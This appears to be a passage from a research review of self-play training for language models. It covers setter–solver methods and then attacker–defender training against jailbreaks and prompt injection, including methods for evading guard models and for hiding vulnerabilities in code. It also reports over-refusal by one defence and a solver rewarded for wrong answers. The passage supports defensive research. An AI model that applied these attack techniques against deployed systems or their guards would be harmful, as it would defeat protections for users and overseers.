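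SPADE's gains also hold on outside tasks. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best fixed-environment method across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. It also gained 5.7 and 13.9 points on two tests of software tool use.

Li, He and colleagues found that R-Zero's scores on outside benchmarks typically levelled off or fell after three rounds of training, drifting back towards those of the untrained model. R-Zero's own training measures did not show this problem. When the researchers compared questions across rounds, and by the steps needed to solve them, they found that repetition was rising. The training penalty for repetitive questions kept falling, which looks like growing variety, but it compares only the wording of questions within one batch. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can become one about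 cars and wheels without requiring any new reasoning.

Their remedy stores earlier questions and penalises new ones that need similar solutions. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average on seven mathematics benchmarks reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. The gains after the third round were confined to mathematics, as the average on the three general reasoning benchmarks was 31.5 after three rounds and 31.4 after five.

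R-Zero particularly needs an outside judge. If the Solver gives the same wrong answer seven times out of ten, that answer becomes the label, and training rewards the Solver for giving it more often. Its average reward could rise from 0.7 to 1 while its accuracy on that question fell to zero. Checking a sample of the labels against verified answers would reveal this problem.

Benchmarks can't show whether a setter and solver have adapted to each other the way Hanabi partners do. Researchers could test this by training two setter-solver pairs separately and then swapping partners.

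| | Setter A's problems | Setter B's problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 26% solved | 10% solved |
| Solver B | 24% solved | 26% solved |

Each solver succeeds about a quarter of the time with its own setter, because the setter earns most at that rate. Those two cells would look the same for good and bad solvers, so it is more useful to compare solvers on the same problems. Solver B does nearly as well as Solver A on A's problems, while Solver A does far worse than Solver B on B's, so B has probably learned more. If both solvers did badly on the other setter's problems, each pair might have settled into its own narrow type of problem. A setter that relied on random tests would also be easy to identify, because every solver, even an untrained one, would succeed at the same rate on its problems.

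## Language models trained as attacker and defender

In another form of self-play, one language model, the attacker, writes inputs meant to make a second model, the defender, fail, and training updates both. The input may be a jailbreak, a request worded to get harmful help that the defender would normally refuse. It may also be a prompt injection, text planted in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. A judge, usually a third model, decides whether each attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that worked.

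A defender can always reply safely by refusing, so its worst case is informative, unlike that of a solver whose problem-setter can win by posing impossible problems. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to every prompt. The proof assumes a reward model that scores unsafe responses below zero and a plain refusal at zero. If some prompt drew a response scoring below zero, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so its equilibrium strategy must hold the defender's average score below zero. But the defender could then score higher by refusing everything, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

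The guarantee covers only responses that the reward model recognises as unsafe, and it holds only at an exact equilibrium. But it makes outside tests easy to interpret, because a single prompt that reliably elicits such a response shows that the defender is not at equilibrium.

Tests of a defender need harmless requests as well as attacks, because a model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Liu and colleagues compared their method with an existing defence called LLM-LAT, which almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B but also reduced the share of harmless test questions the model answered from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

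### Two reasons for a falling attack success rate

Attacks may succeed less often as training goes on because the defender has learned to resist attacks in general, or because the attacker has narrowed to one kind of attack, which the defender has then learned to stop. Suppose there are four kinds of attack, each of which beats the untrained defender 40 per cent of the time.

| What happened in training | Success of kind A | Success of kinds B, C and D | Final rate in training | Rate for an even mix of outside attacks |
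|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker used all four kinds | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Attacker narrowed to kind A | 5% | 40% | 5% | 31% |

The training curve falls from 40 to 5 per cent in both cases. Only attacks from outside the training run reveal the difference.

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) train agents to resist prompt injection. In each of ten rounds, a search program looks for attacks that beat the current defender, and the defender then trains on them. The researchers also ran versions in which one side stayed fixed.

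| Set-up | Attack success, first round | Attack success, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides change | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Attacks stay fixed | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Defender stays fixed | 27.3% | 66.2% |

Training on fixed attacks gave the best final score, with no successful attacks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, however, attacks succeeded against that defender 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for the defender trained against changing attacks. Liu and colleagues saw the same reversal. Their defender trained on a fixed set of attacks quickly reached near-perfect training scores but did worse on most outside benchmarks than one trained by self-play.

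### How attackers narrow

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing directly. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests per iteration. The only reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. If $\bar r$ is the average reward of the 16 attacks and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation, attack $i$ received the training weight

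$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes successful attacks more likely and failed ones less likely, and nothing in the formula rewards the attacker for trying something new.

Tava measured the diversity of attacks on the same request as the average distance between numerical representations of their text, divided by the value for the untrained attacker. After 12 iterations, this ratio was 0.891 when the defender also trained and 0.496 when it stayed fixed. Training the defender delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it. Each figure comes from one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The measure also depends partly on attack length, although length explained only part of the decline.

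Narrowing reinforces itself, apparently because attacks that resemble earlier successes are more likely to work. In the records, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, and an attack whose closest earlier match had succeeded worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than one whose closest match had failed. This was true even when the defender never changed. Halving the attacker's learning rate had little effect on the narrowing.

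Liu and colleagues found an even stronger contrast when they sorted attacks by tactic. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of the attacks by an attacker trained through self-play.

An attacker that narrows to a few kinds of attack is a more serious problem for training than for testing. In testing, an exploiter needs only one winning attack, but a defender trained against a narrow attacker gets no practice against the attacks it has stopped using.

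### Self-RedTeam and CODEL against outside attacks

In Self-RedTeam, a method from Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender, and each role reasons privately before it writes anything the other can see. The attacker rewrites 26,000 starting prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. It can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything. A separate model, WildGuard, judges the results.

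The researchers compared self-play with training the same model as a defender on fixed attacks. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-14B. They also trained both versions to imitate the original model's ordinary answers, to preserve its conversational quality.

| Outside attacks | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
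| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play did better on three of the four sets and tied on DAN. Its largest lead was on WildJailbreak, which is also the least independent test because the starting prompts for training came from another part of the same collection. The defender still fails on 37.2 per cent of the WildJailbreak test prompts, so it is far from the equilibrium in the theorem.

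The attacks in these benchmarks are fixed, so Liu and colleagues also tested three attack methods that adapt to the defender. PAIR rewrites an attack after each failure, AutoDAN improves it by automatic optimisation, and X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation. Self-play roughly halved PAIR's success rate, from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent, and cut AutoDAN's from 17.0 to 10.5 per cent. The success rate of X-Teaming, the strongest of the three and so the most relevant to the worst case, fell only from 76 to 66 per cent. These tests compare self-play only with the original model, so the evidence that self-play beats training on fixed attacks comes from the fixed benchmarks.

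The evidence is mostly against the further possibility that a defender learned to score well with its judge, WildGuard, without becoming safer. Other classifiers scored the adaptive attacks, and self-play still lowered every success rate. A smaller model did better on eight of 11 safety measures when trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, than when trained with WildGuard.

Yang and colleagues show how much fixed benchmarks can overstate a defence's effectiveness. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand to make them less conspicuous, without changing the attacker's goals. The attacks' success rate rose from 8.3 to 54.2 per cent against a defence called TSGuard, and from 6.2 to 20.8 per cent against Meta-SecAlign.

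Their own defender then faced two suites, AutoDojo and ASPI, whose attacks adapt to the model under test. It had trained on neither.

| Defence | AutoDojo | ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 18.9% | 17.5% |
| CODEL | 8.1% | 12.4% |

CODEL's lead is good evidence that its training helps against unfamiliar attackers. But attacks in both suites succeeded against it two to three times as often as on AgentDojo itself, where the rate was 4.2 per cent. Both suites also use AgentDojo's tasks and tools, so only the attacks were new to the defender.

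Yang and colleagues built another test set, LatentDojo, from attacks that their search program found against a fixed defender. CODEL again had the lowest attack success rate. This comparison is less fair, because CODEL had trained for ten rounds against attacks from the same search program, while the rival defences had not trained against any of them.

### Peer Pressure: exchanging attackers and guards

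The clearest way to see which side has improved is to save versions of the attacker and defender during training and play every saved attacker against every saved defender. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did this with attackers that hide security weaknesses in software and defenders that detect them, and ran a smaller version for jailbreaks. It trained four attackers and four defenders together, periodically replacing the weakest on each side.

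In the jailbreak experiment, the defender is a guard model that screens each prompt before it reaches a target model. An attack succeeds only if the guard lets it through and the target then gives a harmful answer. The test used 320 harmful requests that were not in the training data, and a different judge from the one used in training.

| Attacker | Guard | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | WildGuard | 12.4% |
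| Final | WildGuard | 27.8% |
| Final | Co-trained guard, a quarter of the way through training | 38.2% |
| Final | Co-trained guard, halfway through | 31.5% |
| Final | Guard trained against a frozen attacker | 18.6% |
| Final | Final co-trained guard | 9.3% |
| A quarter of the way through | Final co-trained guard | 5.1% |
| Halfway through | Final co-trained guard | 6.4% |

During training, the attackers' success rate against the current guard averaged 11 per cent, with no clear trend. The table shows that learning still occurred. The final attacker beats an early guard 38.2 per cent of the time, and an early attacker beats the final guard 5.1 per cent of the time.

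The rise from 12.4 to 27.8 per cent is the best evidence that the attacker improved in general. WildGuard stayed fixed and took no part in training, so neither a weaker guard nor adaptation to WildGuard can explain the change. However, the co-trained guards were first trained on the same dataset as WildGuard, so they may share its weaknesses. An attacker that learned to exploit those weaknesses in the co-trained guards could also use them against WildGuard.

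Pahwa and colleagues also compare the 27.8 per cent with the 8.9 per cent that ready-made attacks achieve against WildGuard, and describe the final attacker as 3.1 times as successful. But the 8.9 per cent is a share of all 1,725 prompts in that test, about half of which are harmless. Counting only the harmful prompts would raise it to roughly 18 per cent, making the final attacker about 1.6 times as successful.

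The guard's 9.3 per cent is harder to interpret because this attacker was its training opponent. The final attacker succeeds a third as often against the co-trained guard as against WildGuard, but part of that difference could come from the guard's familiarity with the attacker. On the ready-made attacks, which neither guard had trained on, the success rates were 5.3 per cent against the co-trained guard and 9.6 per cent against WildGuard, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The co-trained guard still did better, but by a smaller margin than against its own attacker.

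The same objection applies to the comparison between 9.3 and 18.6 per cent, which Pahwa and colleagues use to argue that the attacker must keep adapting. The co-trained guard had trained against the final attacker, but the guard with 18.6 per cent had not. A fairer comparison would test both guards against an attacker from another training run. The researchers trained with twelve random seeds, so they could swap attackers and guards between runs, as others have paired Hanabi agents that never trained together.

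Their software experiments do provide a neutral comparison. The attacker edits a working program and tries to hide a known kind of weakness in it, and the defender reviews the change. An attack counts only if an exploit works when the researchers run the program in isolation, so the attacker can't earn a reward with code that merely looks dangerous. The table gives the average of the defender's accuracy on vulnerable changes and its accuracy on clean ones. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

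| Defender | Program used in training | Four unseen programs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Trained against a frozen attacker | – | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one defender, both learning | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four attackers and four defenders, all learning | 87.0% | 64.8% |

A changing attacker helps on programs that neither side had seen, but the full method's gain over supervised training falls from 13.0 percentage points on the familiar program to 5.5 on the unseen ones.

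Keeping the attackers varied slightly improved accuracy on the unseen programs. When Pahwa and colleagues stopped replacing the weakest models and dropped the measure that favoured variety, the attackers covered 3.2 of six dimensions of concealment instead of 5.4, and accuracy fell from 64.8 to 63.6 per cent. Five of the 12 runs collapsed, compared with one before.

In the software game, each cell of the matrix of saved versions has 120 valid attacks. Later defenders suppress earlier attackers, later attackers evade earlier defenders, and the attack success rate stays near 14 per cent when both models come from the same stage of training. Some pairings differ from what the two sides' overall strength would predict, by more than sampling error alone should produce. Pahwa and colleagues treat this as only a hint that the models specialised against each other as well as improving, because success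 rates close to zero can create such differences on their own.

### GPT-Red as training attacker and as test

OpenAI has applied the method on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of recent GPT-5 models. Most of its training was on prompt-injection tasks, in which it could alter only one untrusted part of the defender's task, such as a search result or a few ordinary files. The attacker could try drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Defenders earned reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

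Early attackers trained against a single defender often came to use only one class of attack, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against many defenders. In an early run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one model did not always beat the others, which suggests that the attacker was finding weaknesses specific to each model.

In a controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of self-play against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender version, so they had not simply traded old skills for new ones. They also report that attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and worse against held-out ones. They give no data for this, but it fits the narrowing that Tava measured.

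GPT-Red also succeeded outside its training tasks. It found more working attacks than human testers in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. After practising on a simulation, it also met all three goals set for it against an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. Together with the checkpoint results, this is strong evidence that GPT-Red is a good attacker in general.

The results for the defender, GPT-5.6, are more complicated. Wallace and colleagues added GPT-Red's attacks to its training and then tested it in several ways.

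| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Attacks adapt to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest half of a set of attacks, with the weaker half used in training | GPT-Red | No | Resists more than half |
| New live attacks in the 2025 competition scenarios | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% succeed |
| Original attacks from the competition | Humans | No | None succeed, after correction of one grading error |
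| Attempts to override instructions, six sets | GPT-Red for five, an outside benchmark for one | No | Large gains over GPT-5.1 on all six |

To make these tests demanding, the researchers kept the strongest attacks out of training, along with one dataset from each area and the whole area of agentic coding. Across these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks. In the live test, the researchers gave GPT-Red access to the model and left out OpenAI's system-level safeguards, which should make attacks easier than in practice.

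Most of the attacks still come from GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 was trained on earlier attacks from GPT-Red. GPT-Red is therefore not a held-out opponent, even if these particular attacks were held out. OpenAI had also used precursors of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2, so the steady fall in attack success from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 reflects both general progress and increasing adaptation to one line of attackers.

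The human attacks are independent in this sense, and GPT-5.6's perfect result on them is encouraging. But people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed, so the attackers could not adapt to it. A perfect score also doesn't show how much stronger an attack the model could withstand. No row of the table has an attacker that was both independent of GPT-Red and able to adapt to GPT-5.6.

The figure of under 4 per cent also depends on how successes are counted. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as broken if any of several attacks succeeds, but for GPT-5.6 they average over attempts. An average of 4 per cent could mean that GPT-Red always wins in 4 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest, or that it wins 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. The difference matters if an attacker can try again. After 25 independent attempts at each scenario, GPT-Red would have broken 4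 per cent of them in the first case and 64 per cent in the second.

The main results do not include an attacker trained from scratch against the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and in the live test it could revise its drafts but was not trained further against the new model. Researchers could freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it. Starting from a model outside the GPT family would reduce the chance that the new attacker shares GPT-Red's tendencies.

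Such an attacker might win too rarely at first to learn anything, so it could start against GPT-5.1 and move on to later models, much as Timbers and colleagues strengthened their Go exploiter's opponent in stages. Once it matched GPT-Red's 4 per cent success rate, it would have enough successes to learn from. If every attempt had that chance, about half of all groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. A final rate far above 4 per cent would mean that some of GPT-5.6's measured robustness came from familiarity with GPT-Red. If several new attackers levelled off near 4 per cent after long training, familiarity would be a much less likely explanation for that robustness.
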